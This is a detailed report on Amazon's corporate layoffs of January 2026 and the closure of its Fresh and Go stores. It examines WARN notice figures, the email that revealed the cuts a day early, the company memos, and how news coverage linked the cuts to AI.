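- How far automation, AI or offshoring had influenced the cuts, and which functions Amazon had replaced or consolidated.
- How employees could move to other jobs at Amazon, how many had done so, and whether they received preference.
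- How Amazon was identifying jobs that AI might replace in future, and what it was doing to prevent further losses.
- What Amazon was spending on retraining, if anything.

Full answers to the first two questions would have supplied much of the evidence missing from the public record. A breakdown by job category would show whether the Washington figures were typical. The question about offshoring is useful because a US layoff notice looks the same whether AI has taken over the work or Amazon has moved it abroad.

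Neither Amazon nor Gallego's office appears to have published a reply, and a single senator cannot force a company to give one. By the day after Gallego wrote, more than 1,000 Amazon employees had signed an open letter about the company's approach to AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI*). In March 2026, after the second round of cuts, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon and seven other large companies to ask why they were laying people off despite high profits and recent tax cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026, *Warren Probes Meta, Microsoft, Target, Companies on Mass Layoffs Despite Strong Financials*).

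## The closure of Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go stores, January 27, 2026

On January 27, 2026, the day before it announced the 16,000 corporate cuts, Amazon said it would close all its Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go stores. The closures eliminated about 9,300 store jobs, according to notices filed in eight states. These jobs are not part of the 16,000, though some reports treated the two announcements as a single round of layoffs.

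### The two chains

Amazon Go was a chain of convenience stores that sold snacks, drinks and ready-to-eat meals. The first opened to Amazon employees in Seattle in 2016 and to the public in 2018, according to Newsday. Amazon Fresh was a mass-market grocery chain that began in Woodland Hills, California, in 2020. Amazon had already tried and closed several other kinds of shop, including bookstores, electronics kiosks and a clothing chain (Wahba, 2026, *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores*).

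D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon to close Amazon Go, Amazon Fresh locations* that Amazon had 57 Fresh stores and 15 Go stores left when it announced the closures. Wahba counted 58 Fresh stores and 14 Go stores, also a total of 72.

Amazon was already closing Go and Fresh stores well before January 2026. Go had been shrinking since 2023, when it had 30 stores. Fresh had grown from 44 stores over the same period, but Amazon kept closing individual locations. Chain Store Age reported that Amazon closed two in California and Virginia in early 2025 and also planned to close all 19 Fresh stores in the United Kingdom. A store in Plainview, New York, closed that September after less than a year.

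### Cashierless checkout and the palm scanner

The Go stores used a system called Just Walk Out, which let customers shop without scanning anything or standing in a checkout line. Cameras and sensors tracked the items each customer took from the shelves, and Amazon charged the customer automatically when they left.

Such a system needs a way to identify the customer to charge. One option was Amazon One, a palm scanner that Amazon introduced in 2020 at two Go stores in Seattle. When a customer signed up, the system scanned their palm, turned the image into a unique "palm signature" and linked it to a payment card. The customer could then enter or pay by holding a hand over a reader. The scan could also present a loyalty card at an ordinary checkout or let an employee into an office, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon discontinuing Amazon One palm payment at retailers in June*. Some newer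 Fresh stores also had palm readers and the Dash Cart, a "smart" shopping cart.

Amazon sold the scanner to other businesses, including stadiums and airports, and extended it to more than 500 Whole Foods stores in 2023. GeekWire (2026) reported that the scanner raised privacy concerns and that artists protested its use at Red Rocks, a concert venue near Denver, in 2022.

Amazon told users on January 27 that Amazon One would end at all retail businesses on June 3, 2026, citing "limited customer adoption." When it announced the Whole Foods expansion, Amazon said the service had been used more than 3 million times at over 400 locations. The company promised to delete customers' data, including palm data, after the service ended. Patients could still check in with the palm scanners at healthcare sites that already had them.

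### Why Amazon closed the shops

Amazon wrote in its announcement that it had seen "encouraging signals" in the stores but had not found a distinctive enough experience "with the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion." In other words, it did not think it could open many more of them profitably. The announcement gives no sales or profit figures for either chain, so outsiders cannot tell from it how badly the stores were doing.

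Neil Saunders of the research firm GlobalData blamed the shops themselves, telling Wahba that physical retail requires skill in choosing and presenting goods and that neither chain had shown it. Wahba also found the merchandise at Go dull. Faster checkout could shorten a visit, but it gave customers little reason to choose these shops over others.

Amazon planned to put more money into Whole Foods, the grocery chain it bought in 2017. Whole Foods had more than 550 stores, and Amazon expected to open over 100 more in the next few years. These would include Whole Foods Market Daily Shops, small stores that sell ready-made meals, coffee and everyday essentials, much as Go did. Amazon had five Daily Shops and planned five more by the end of 2026.

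Some of the closed shops would also become Whole Foods stores. Amazon had not said which, and GeekWire expected only a limited number of Fresh sites to reopen this way.

The Fresh brand would continue online. Amazon already delivered groceries in more than 5,000 US cities and towns, and it planned to offer same-day delivery of fresh food in more places during 2026. It said that same-day sales of perishable groceries had grown 40-fold since January 2025, but it had only added perishables to the service that year, and sales started from a very low base. Amazon was also testing delivery in about 30 minutes in several cities.

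Amazon also still planned to open new kinds of store. It was building a 230,000-square-foot store outside Chicago that would sell groceries and general merchandise and compete with Walmart, according to Food Trade News' *Amazon to Close Amazon Go & Amazon Fresh Stores* (2026). The store was due to be finished by 2027.

### Closing dates and terms

Most of the stores closed on February 1, five days after the announcement. Secret Seattle reported that those in California would stay open for another 45 days. Pasadena Now (2026) attributed the delay to a state requirement of 60 days' notice before a mass layoff or closure.

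Federal law also requires 60 days' notice, but a company can close a shop sooner if it keeps the staff on its payroll. Amazon did this outside California. The two remaining Fresh stores on Long Island, for example, had closed by early February, but their employees' jobs did not officially end until April 28. Amazon gave shop workers at least 90 days' notice, which is more than federal law requires but the minimum in New York.

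Amazon said it was trying to find affected employees work elsewhere in the company, including in its warehouses and delivery operations. Those who accepted another Amazon job before their last day would not be laid off, so fewer people may have lost their jobs than the notices listed.

### The jobs lost, state by state

Amazon did not publish a national total of the jobs it was cutting, and it declined to comment when The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, asked for a number. But the WARN notices are a fairly complete record of the cuts.

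| State | Shops closing | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| California | 22 | 3,855 |
| Illinois | More than 12 | 1,545 |
| Pennsylvania | 6 | 983 |
| New Jersey | 4 | Up to 798 |
| Maryland | 5 | 742 |
| Virginia | 5 | 691 |
| Washington | 11 | 401 |
| New York | 2 | 308 |
| Total | More than 67 | About 9,300 |

In the most detailed notice, for Virginia, Amazon (2026) listed 165 jobs in Alexandria, 144 in Lorton, 134 in Falls Church, and 124 each in Fairfax and Franconia. Of the 691 employees, 508 were retail store associates, 159 worked in prepared food, and 24 were managers.

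Dailyfly's *Amazon Files Notice for over 2,000 Job Cuts in Washington State* (2026) reports 401 job cuts from the store closures in Washington. Three Fresh stores accounted for 320 of them, according to GeekWire, while the Go stores had 4 to 17 employees each. Because the Go stores were also much smaller, the difference in staffing does not show how much labor cashierless checkout saved.

California had by far the most losses. The California Employment Development Department listed 22 store closures, with 131 to 215 jobs at each. The Maryland Department of Labor's *2026 WARN/ESA Log* (2026) lists five stores with 118 to 184 jobs each. All six Pennsylvania stores were in the Philadelphia area, and the largest, in the Northern Liberties neighborhood, employed 205 people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon to lay off nearly 1,000 Philly-area workers* (2026).

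Daily Voice's *Amazon, Blue Cross Among Biggest NJ Layoffs In Early 2026* (2026) lists 871 Amazon job cuts in New Jersey. Of these, 798 were in Bergen, Passaic and Monmouth counties, where the four Fresh stores named by New Jersey 101.5 (2026) were. The other 73 were in Hudson County or not assigned to a county, and were probably office or remote jobs.

Illinois Policy's *Amazon Fresh cuts 1,545 Illinois jobs in January* (2026) gives the Illinois total but does not separate store jobs from other jobs. Nearly all of the jobs must have been in stores, though, because employers across the state reported only 152 layoffs that month that were not part of a complete closure.

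The national total is probably not much higher than 9,300 jobs. The seven states other than Illinois had 47 of the 57 Fresh stores, which leaves only ten for Illinois and any other states. Any Go stores missing from the count would add few jobs if they were as small as those in Washington.

### Why these jobs are not part of the 16,000

The 16,000 cuts were to corporate roles, while the closures affected people who stocked shelves, prepared food and ran stores. In Washington, Amazon filed one notice for the 401 store jobs and another for 2,198 corporate jobs, and GeekWire stated that the store cuts were separate from the corporate layoffs. In California's list, the notices for the store closures are dated January 28 and those for the office layoffs are dated January 29.

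Adding the store jobs to the 16,000 would give a total of more than 25,000 and overstate the corporate cuts by more than half. Reuters' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI* (2026) encouraged this confusion by describing the store announcement as the beginning of the corporate job cuts.

State totals can be misleading for the same reason. In late April, as the layoffs took effect, a Newsweek article published as Miami Herald's *Amazon layoffs hit four states this week* reported 4,865 Amazon layoffs in California and about 2,600 in Washington. Both figures combine shop and office jobs, as the article made clear, but the mix in the two states was very different:

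| State | Shop jobs | Corporate jobs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3,855 | 1,025 | 4,880 |
| Washington | 401 | 2,198 | 2,599 |

The California notices add up to 15 more jobs than Newsweek reported. Nearly four-fifths of the jobs in the notices were in stores, so the total is almost five times the number of corporate layoffs. In Washington, most of the jobs cut were corporate.

The closures and the 16,000 corporate job cuts may overlap slightly. Wahba reported that the corporate layoffs included some related to Go and Fresh, presumably office staff who had supported the two chains, but gave no number. The corporate total includes those employees but not the shop workers.

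### How the closures compare with the corporate cuts

Both the store closures and the corporate layoffs involved ending businesses that Amazon considered weak. Reuters described this as one of Jassy's aims, along with reducing bureaucracy. The closures most closely resemble the October cuts in video games, where Amazon also stopped much of its own work without leaving the field entirely.

The closures also freed money for other uses. Wahba noted that Amazon was shifting resources to AI data centers at the time, but the company presented the closures as a way to invest in Whole Foods and delivery. The savings could help pay for any of these, but the announcement does not connect the closures to AI spending.

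Amazon's main explanation for the corporate cuts, that it was removing layers of management, does not fit the store closures. Managers held about 3.5% of the jobs in the Virginia notice, compared with about 22% of the corporate jobs that Amazon cut in Washington in October. The Virginia stores had one manager for every 28 other employees, which is far more employees per manager than Jassy had been seeking in the company's offices.

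The closures are not evidence that AI replaced shop workers either. Their jobs ended because Amazon closed the shops, and the work of selling groceries continued at Whole Foods, in delivery and at competitors. Automated checkout could have replaced only part of what they did. Almost a quarter of the employees listed in the Virginia notice worked in food preparation, and the store associates' job title does not show how much time they spent on checkout.

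The Go stores lost their cashierless technology, Just Walk Out, because the stores closed. Amazon still sells the system to other businesses, and said in its announcement that more than 360 third-party locations in five countries used it. It said the system had cut waits at one hospital cafeteria from 25 minutes to 3. Amazon was also using it to sell meals to employees in break rooms at more than 40 of its North American warehouses, and planned to add many more in 2026.

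## The announcement of January 28, 2026, and the email that revealed it a day early

Amazon announced the 16,000 corporate cuts on the morning of Wednesday, January 28. Reporters had described the plan six days earlier. On Tuesday evening, some AWS employees received a message about the layoffs that Amazon had apparently meant to send the next morning. The announcement did not mention AI, though much of the news coverage did.

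### Reports of a second round

On Thursday, January 22, Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, sources say* (2026) cited two people familiar with Amazon's plans, who expected the cuts to begin as soon as the following Tuesday. They listed AWS, retail, Prime Video and human resources among the divisions that would lose jobs, but warned that the details could change.

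Bloomberg published a similar report that afternoon, which Transport Topics also ran as *Amazon Prepares to Cut Thousands More Corporate Employees*. Bloomberg noted that the two rounds fell on either side of the holiday quarter, Amazon's busiest, as the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 had. Retailers have reason to avoid reorganizing their offices in December, so the holidays may explain part of the three-month gap between the rounds. Amazon declined to comment to either news agency.

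Jassy gave an interview to the technology publication The Information that week at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that he again blamed overhiring during the pandemic for the extra layers of management and said Amazon was not replacing laid-off workers with AI. Amazon could still have cut jobs to pay for AI or to keep up with faster competitors.

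### The email of January 27

The message reached AWS staff on Tuesday evening, hours after Amazon announced that it would close its Fresh and Go stores. It came in a calendar invitation titled "Send project Dawn email," according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Confirms 16,000 Layoffs Following Accidental Email*. Colleen Aubrey, senior vice president of applied AI solutions at AWS, wrote the message, but an executive assistant sent it. Business Insider, which heard about the invitation from employees, wrote only that an assistant appeared to have sent it. Briefly's *Some Amazon employees get 'Project Dawn' calendar invitation discussing upcoming job cuts* reproduces part of the Business Insider story.

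Aubrey's message told staff that Amazon had finished notifying affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica. But Amazon had not yet notified them, or even confirmed that it was planning layoffs, according to *Amazon bungles Wednesday layoff plan with misfired internal email* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. Recipients wrote on Slack that the Wednesday meeting in the invitation was canceled "almost immediately," but none of the reports gives an exact time. It is also unclear how many people received the message.

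The message was probably meant to go out later. The calendar event was set for 5 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, and its title reads more like a reminder to send an email than the name of a meeting. Aubrey seems to have drafted the text to be sent after the notifications were complete, and someone then shared the reminder with the email's intended recipients.

The timing of the news fits this explanation. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026) went online at 7:13 p.m. Pacific on Tuesday and noted that the email referred to a separate message from Galetti that Amazon did not appear to have sent. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Faces Job Losses as Amazon Slashes Thousands in Global Overhaul* (2026) says employees there reported receiving layoff notices from 5 a.m. on Wednesday (3 a.m. in Seattle). Galetti's memo was public by 4:20 a.m. Pacific, when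 Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) quoted it. An email from Aubrey at 5 a.m. Pacific would have come after both.

The Tico Times reported that some workers in Costa Rica told local media they had learned of their dismissals through emails sent on Tuesday, the day before the announcement. If those emails were individual notices, Amazon had already begun telling people, and Aubrey's message was only partly wrong. But the workers may have been describing Aubrey's message itself.

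The error confirmed that layoffs were coming, but employees who had not been notified and believed the notifications were complete could reasonably have thought their jobs were safe.

Aubrey described the layoffs as a continuation of more than a year's work on "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy," the same reasons Galetti would give the next morning. The near-identical wording suggests that Amazon had agreed on its explanation in advance. None of the passages reporters quoted mentions AI.

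Unlike the leak of January 2023, this one does not seem to have changed Amazon's schedule. Bloomberg reported the announcement about nine hours after it reported the email.

### What is known of the name Project Dawn

Amazon had not explained the name when Outlook Business covered the email in *More Job Cuts At Amazon?*, and reporters interpreted the name slightly differently. TechRepublic took it to be an internal code name for the layoffs. GeekWire, citing Business Insider, called it "an internal efficiency initiative," and Storyboard18 described it similarly.

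The difference matters a little because an efficiency initiative could include more than layoffs and could have begun before January. The invitation supports only the narrower reading, since the "project Dawn email" was about job cuts.

There is no good evidence that Project Dawn was a plan to replace employees with AI. The words "applied AI solutions" in Aubrey's title refer to her part of AWS. In her message, she attributed the cuts to management layers and bureaucracy.

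The word "dawn" may have no special meaning. The notice that Amazon (2026) sent to Virginia about its store closures, also dated January 28, appears on the state's website under the title "Amazon Project Papaya." If Amazon chose that name, it was giving its job cuts code names with no obvious connection to their purpose.

### Galetti's memo compared with October's

Galetti's memo of January 28 is shorter than the one she wrote in October and gives fewer reasons for the cuts. The two texts, both on Amazon's website, compare as follows:

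| Subject | October 28, 2025 | January 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | An "overall reduction" of about 14,000 corporate roles | About 16,000 roles affected "across Amazon" |
| Purpose | Fewer layers, more ownership, less bureaucracy, and resources for the "biggest bets" | Fewer layers, more ownership, less bureaucracy |
| Timing | Continues the work begun in 2024 | Some teams had not finished their changes in October |
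| AI | A transformative technology that helps companies innovate faster | Not mentioned |
| Finding another job at Amazon | 90 days for most employees, with priority for internal candidates | 90 days for most US employees |
| Hiring | Will continue in "key strategic areas" | Will continue in "strategic areas" |
| Further cuts | More layers to remove and "efficiency gains" to make in 2026 | No plan for broad cuts every few months, but teams will make "adjustments" |

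October's 14,000 may be a net figure, but January's 16,000 was the number of roles the cuts would affect, and Galetti mentioned hiring separately. The usual total of 30,000, which adds the two, could therefore understate the number of jobs Amazon cut. But some of the affected employees would find other jobs at Amazon, so fewer people would leave than the announcements suggest.

The January memo also does not specify that the 16,000 roles were corporate ones. A spokesperson for Amazon Canada told CTV News that it was "a global number of impacted corporate employees," but would not give figures for individual countries. Amazon also declined to tell HR Dive's sister publication which departments were affected.

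In October, Galetti anticipated the question of why a company that was doing well needed to cut jobs, and answered it partly by pointing to AI. She did not address it in January, although Amazon's profit in the most recent quarter had risen nearly 40%, to about $21 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In her January memo, Galetti repeated only one phrase from the October answer, that the world was changing quickly. She left out the discussion of AI as an example of that change, which had followed in October. She also left out the "efficiency gains" she had expected in 2026 and her reference to what Jassy had said about that year, which had been the October memo's closest link to his forecast that AI would shrink the workforce.

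Galetti did not define "strategic areas," a phrase broad enough to cover groceries and delivery as well as AI. AI was surely one of the areas she had in mind, because Amazon's capital spending passed $100 billion in 2025 and went mainly toward more computing capacity for AWS, according to HR Dive. But the phrase was not a new way of saying AI, since she had used almost the same one in October, in a memo that discussed AI openly.

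Amazon has not explained why it dropped the AI passage. Jassy had twice denied that AI was behind the layoffs, so Galetti may have left the passage out because it did not apply. She may also have wanted to avoid more headlines about AI taking jobs, since the October passage had produced many. Either motive could explain the omission, so it is weak evidence about the cause of the cuts.

### How news reports supplied the link to AI

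Many reports on January 28 connected the layoffs to AI anyway. They relied mainly on Galetti's October memo and Jassy's June 2025 forecast.

Reuters' description of the October memo changed during the week. On January 22, Reuters reported that Amazon had tied the October cuts to the rise of AI, and quoted Galetti's sentence about faster innovation. The story also included Jassy's denial on the October earnings call, but omitted his qualification, "not right now, at least." By the evening of January 27, the version on BNN Bloomberg said Amazon had linked the October cuts to "the increased use of artificial intelligence," and omitted both the quotation and the denial.

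The next day, KSL's *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI and efficiency* went further, saying Amazon had blamed the October cuts on AI and concerns about corporate culture. Galetti's October argument was about speed, and she had not written that Amazon was replacing the employees it laid off with AI.

KSL also put a list of key takeaways, produced with the help of large language models and reviewed by its editors, above the Reuters story. One takeaway attributes the workforce changes to advances in AI and, in the same sentence, cites Galetti on the possibility of further cuts. A reader could easily think that Galetti had named AI as the cause in January, but her memo did not mention AI.

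*Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026) cited Jassy's forecast of a smaller corporate workforce alongside Amazon's statements about overhiring. GeekWire mentioned the forecast as background, and The Philadelphia Inquirer published an Associated Press account that also included his October statement that the cuts were about culture. Citing the forecast was fair, since the workforce was now shrinking as Jassy had told employees to expect. But he made the forecast seven months before the January announcement, and it cannot establish why Amazon chose these particular jobs.

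Other reports implied a connection between AI and the layoffs without citing any statement. *Amazon to cut 16,000 jobs worldwide*, an AFP story carried by LexisNexis, described Amazon as trying to streamline "amid its major push into AI." That is accurate, but it leaves unclear whether the push caused the layoffs or only happened at the same time. Bloomberg's headline gave only Amazon's stated reason, bureaucracy.

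### The size of the cuts

The 16,000 jobs look very different depending on which group of employees they are compared with:

| Cuts | Share of 350,000 corporate employees | Share of all 1.58 million employees |
|---|---|---|
| October: 14,000 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| January: 16,000 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Both: 30,000 | 8.6% | 1.9% |

The corporate percentages are more useful because warehouse and delivery workers were not at risk in these rounds. Several news outlets rounded the combined share up to "nearly 10%," though 8.6% is closer to 9%.

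All the corporate percentages depend on Amazon's count from early 2023. The two rounds removed 10% of the corporate workforce if the true number before the cuts was 300,000, or 7.5% if it was 400,000. The January percentage also doesn't account for the employees cut in October who had already left. Subtracting all 14,000 from the starting figure raises January's share from 4.6% to 4.8%.

The January 2026 round was smaller than the one announced in January 2023, which covered just over 18,000 roles. Together, however, the two recent rounds are Amazon's largest set of cuts, exceeding the 27,000 of 2022 and 2023 by 3,000. As shares of the corporate workforce, the two sets of cuts are too close to rank with the available figures.

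### The promise about a "new rhythm"

Galetti expected employees to ask whether the January cuts were the start of "a new rhythm," in which Amazon would "announce broad reductions every few months." She answered, "That's not our plan."

The question was reasonable after two large rounds of cuts in three months, especially if some managers had known about the second since October, as Bloomberg's sources said.

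In the next sentence of the memo, Galetti limited the promise considerably. She wrote that every team would keep evaluating its "ownership, speed, and capacity to invent for customers" and would "make adjustments as appropriate," which could include layoffs as well as reorganizations or hiring. She added that this had never been more important, which suggests that teams were unlikely to leave their staffing unchanged.

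Amazon could therefore keep to this plan and still lay people off. A cut in one division would be an adjustment rather than a "broad reduction," and even another companywide round would be consistent with Galetti's words if it came long enough afterward. She was also describing a plan, which Amazon could change. Announcing another companywide cut of 10,000 or more that spring would clearly have broken the promise.

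Some headlines overstated the promise. CRN Asia's *Amazon confirms 16,000 layoffs to remove ‘bureaucracy’* added in its headline that Amazon had "no plans for more cuts ahead," which Galetti had not written. Hallam more accurately reported that further cuts were possible but that Amazon did not intend them to become regular. The company did make smaller cuts later in 2026. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) reported a December round of fewer than 1,000 jobs.

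### How investors and officials reacted

Amazon's share price barely moved on the morning of January 28. It was up less than 1% before the market opened, according to KSL, and later down 0.64% at $243.12, according to *What's Going On With Amazon Stock Wednesday?* (Perry, 2026).

In the analysts' notes that Perry collected, Wedbush expected the planned Whole Foods stores to increase Amazon's share of the perishable food market, and Bank of America also liked the grocery strategy. KeyBanc raised its revenue estimates for the next three years because of growth in retail and cloud computing. None of the passages Perry quoted discusses the savings from cutting 16,000 jobs.

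Traders had probably taken most of the news into account before Galetti's memo appeared, because Reuters had published the 30,000 figure in October and reported the timing of the second round on January 22. Any change in the share price on January 28 would mainly have reflected the small difference between what they expected and what Amazon announced, so it does not show that investors considered the layoffs unimportant.

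J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told HR Dive's sister publication that Amazon was not replacing employees with AI. He saw the layoffs and store closures as financial decisions that freed money for AI infrastructure. Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group thought Amazon was still correcting its pandemic hiring and called the cuts "trimming and right-sizing." Bickley's explanation is close to Jassy's, while Gownder's conflicts with Jassy's statement in October that the cuts were "not really financially driven." Both analysts were interpreting public information, so neither opinion settles why Amazon made the cuts.

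In Seattle, the main worry was the local economy. Amazon had around 50,000 corporate employees in the region, and the metropolitan area's unemployment rate had already reached 5.1%, which Nickelsburg attributed to technology layoffs. Jon Scholes, president of the Downtown Seattle Association, told GeekWire that a "workforce change of this scale has ripple effects on the community." He added that the technology industry had helped pay for the city's investments in housing, public safety and economic development for about 20 years.

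Amazon employed close to 15,000 people in Costa Rica, one of its largest bases outside the United States, and did not disclose how many of them would lose their jobs. When The Tico Times reported on the cuts the next day, Costa Rica's government had not commented on possible help for laid-off workers.

However, Costa Rica's government had recently made it easier for Amazon to employ fewer people there. On January 5, President Rodrigo Chaves and his foreign trade minister signed an agreement that lowered the company's minimum employment commitment under its free trade zone arrangement from 16,000 workers to 8,000, according to Q Costa Rica's *Amazon lowers job target in Costa Rica from 16,000 to 8,000* (2026). Amazon had requested the reduction, citing changes in its global model.

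The company had about 15,000 employees in Costa Rica and could now cut nearly half of those jobs and still meet the minimum. It may not have intended to cut that many, but before it announced the January layoffs, it had evidently asked for more room to cut jobs there.

The clearest response in the US Congress was Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter of March 16. Her office's announcement, *Warren Probes Meta, Microsoft, Target, Companies on Mass Layoffs* (2026), contrasted Amazon's layoffs with a 44.5% increase in its profits in 2025 and what it described as an 87% tax cut. Warren asked whether the job cuts were an example of "unchecked corporate greed" and requested answers by March 30. Gallego had asked Amazon in December how much AI had influenced its layoffs, but the announcement of Warren's letter does not mention AI.

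## Who lost their jobs and on what terms

The best record of who lost their jobs in January 2026 is a notice Amazon filed in Washington, its home state. It covers 2,198 people, about 14% of the 16,000, and lists their job titles. Software engineers were the largest group. Amazon gave most affected US employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company, and the first of those who did not find one left on April 28.

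### The Washington notice

Washington's layoff law applies when a company lays off at least 50 full-time employees at one site within 30 days. The employer must notify the state, the employees and the community's chief elected official 60 days ahead and list the job titles of everyone affected, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. The state then publishes the notice without the employees' personal details.

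When a news service asked how many of the 16,000 jobs were in the Seattle area, an Amazon spokesperson replied, "We aren't breaking down by city," according to Daily Fly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs*. Amazon gave the number in its notice to the state, dated January 30.

Halverson reports in *Amazon lays off almost 2,200 Seattle-area employees* that more than 1,400 of the 2,198 people laid off worked in Seattle and about 630 in nearby Bellevue. The other fewer than 170 people worked elsewhere in the state or remotely. Amazon cut the Bellevue jobs even though it had been adding offices there.

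GeekWire found that more than half of the cuts, or at least 1,100 jobs, were in Amazon's core product and engineering organizations. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* gives the most detailed account of the job titles. Software development engineers at levels I (the most junior), II and III were among the largest groups and together accounted for hundreds of jobs. Product managers, project managers and other engineers came next, including those working on data, security and quality testing.

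Amazon also cut applied scientists, research scientists, designers, economists and solutions architects, who help customers plan how to use AWS. Dozens of administrative, executive and human resources assistants lost their jobs too. All three levels of software engineer were among the largest groups cut, so the layoffs went well beyond junior programmers, though CRN did not give a count for each level.

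### How the January cuts differed from October's

The two Washington notices are similar in size, but the mix of jobs changed:

| Subject | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut in Washington | 2,303 | 2,198 |
| Share of the worldwide round | 16% | 14% |
| Jobs cut in Seattle | About 1,800 | More than 1,400 |
| Largest group | Software engineers (more than 600) | Software engineers (hundreds) |
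| Manager-level titles | More than 500 | No reliable count |
| Other jobs hit hard | Recruiting, human resources, legal, tax, advertising sales, video games | Engineering management, program management, technical product jobs |
| Departures | January 26 to May 26 | April 28 to late June |

Software engineers were the largest group on both lists, but a larger share of the January cuts came from Amazon's main technology teams. If Bloomberg was right that managers could choose between cutting in October and waiting until the new year, the simplest explanation is that more of the technology teams waited. The shift would then reflect how long each team took to plan its cuts, and would not be evidence that Amazon had a new reason for cutting engineers.

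### What the titles show about management layers

Amazon said it was removing layers, and the job titles in the notice offer some support for this. GeekWire reported "a significant number" of "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in software and product teams, which it took as a sign that Amazon was removing layers of oversight. People at that level often supervise other managers. CRN also found several directors on the list, in finance, software development, research science, design and creative marketing.

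The number of managers who lost their jobs is harder to determine. CRN's *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs* puts it in the hundreds, but that figure includes product managers, technical program managers and customer success managers, many of whom supervise nobody. It also includes software development managers, who are much more likely to run a team.

If managers held about 22% of the jobs cut, as they did in Washington in October, the January notice would include roughly 480 managers and 1,700 other employees. At the same share, all 30,000 cuts would include about 6,600 managers and 23,400 others. If Amazon started with 350,000 corporate employees and seven individual contributors per manager, those cuts would raise the ratio to about 7.6, an increase of less than 9%. On these assumptions, Amazon cut a larger share of its managers than of its other corporate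 staff, but it also cut between three and four other employees for every manager.

The notice lists titles but not reporting lines, so even an exact count of managers would not show whether Amazon removed layers. Suppose a director has four senior managers, each of whom supervises three team managers. If Amazon cuts one senior manager and divides that person's teams among the other three, it has fewer managers but the same number of layers. It removes a layer only if it cuts all four and has the team managers report directly to the director.

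Cutting layers of management explains the job losses least well for the engineers at levels I to III, who do not normally manage anyone. Amazon may have cut them because it was merging teams, dropping projects or correcting the overhiring that Jassy had described. It may also have expected AI to reduce the number of engineers it needed, or moved some of the work elsewhere.

Washington requires employers to disclose in a layoff notice whether the layoff results from relocating or contracting out the work. GeekWire, CRN and Halverson mention no such disclosure in their reports on Amazon's January notice, which suggests that Amazon did not make one. The state does not require employers to disclose automation, so Amazon could have filed the same notice whether or not AI had taken over any of the work.

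### Cuts in other states

Amazon's notices in California list 1,025 corporate job cuts. Briefly's *Amazon eliminating 700-plus Bay Area jobs* reports 272 in Sunnyvale, 233 in Santa Clara, 103 in San Francisco, 89 in East Palo Alto and 72 in Mountain View. The other 256 were in Southern California, according to People Matters.

The California cuts were spread over 27 offices, and none of the notices announced an office closure, according to a press report quoted in Briefly's *Huge Amazon layoff hits 27 California offices*. The 14 offices outside the Bay Area lost an average of 18 people each. Amazon was therefore shrinking its California teams rather than leaving any one place. As in Washington, software engineers were hit particularly hard, with dozens listed at several offices.

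Amazon laid off about 135 corporate employees at 1440 Broadway in Manhattan, according to Fox Business' *Hundreds of NYC roles reportedly included in Amazon’s job reduction plan*, which relies on the New York Post. The story adds that more than 100 other New York employees lost their jobs, but attributes this to one unnamed source, who expected further filings. Even with those employees included, the total is well below that of October's round, when Amazon laid off 660 Manhattan employees, including 233 in a single building, according to CoStar News' *These two Manhattan office buildings are set to bear the brunt*.

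Much less is clear about the cuts in Virginia, where Amazon has its second headquarters, HQ2. About 8,500 people worked there in January 2026, and Amazon declined to say how many in the state would lose their jobs, Virginia Business reported. Amazon had expected to create 25,000 jobs at HQ2 when it chose the site in 2018. The October layoffs had left HQ2 largely unaffected, according to ARLnow. Amazon's January notice to Virginia listed 691 jobs, all in Fresh stores, so that figure can't be used to estimate cuts at HQ2.

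The notices from Washington, California and New York account for about a fifth of the worldwide total:

| Place | Corporate jobs cut | Share of the 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 2,198 | 13.7% |
| California | 1,025 | 6.4% |
| New York City | 135 | 0.8% |
| Total | 3,358 | 21.0% |
| Not covered by these notices | About 12,600 | 79.0% |

Counting the 100 or so extra jobs reported in New York and the 73 New Jersey jobs that were probably corporate would lower the remainder only to about 12,500. Some of the remaining jobs were in other states, including at offices with cuts too small to require a notice, and others were abroad. Because the Washington list covers only one job in seven and comes from Amazon's main headquarters, the mix of jobs elsewhere could be quite different. The California notices make it more likely that many engineers lost their jobs elsewhere too, but Silicon Valley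 is also an engineering center.

### Cuts outside the United States

Amazon did not publish a breakdown of the job cuts by country. AWS declined to tell CRN how many of its employees were losing their jobs, what they did or which parts of the business they worked in.

Colleen Aubrey, whose previous message had gone out early on January 27, and Prasad Kalyanaraman, the vice president in charge of AWS infrastructure, told AWS staff in a memo that the company had finished notifying people in the United States and Canada. Elsewhere, they said, AWS was following local processes, which could include "time for consultation with employee representatives" and might take longer.

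In much of Europe, an employer planning a large layoff must consult employee representatives before making the dismissals final. In Britain, for example, a company that proposes to cut 100 or more jobs at one site within 90 days must begin consulting at least 45 days before the first dismissal takes effect. The consultation must cover ways to avoid or reduce dismissals, so the number first proposed is not final. Some of the 16,000 cuts Amazon announced were presumably still subject to consultation, and the employees affected may have waited weeks to learn whether they would be dismissed.

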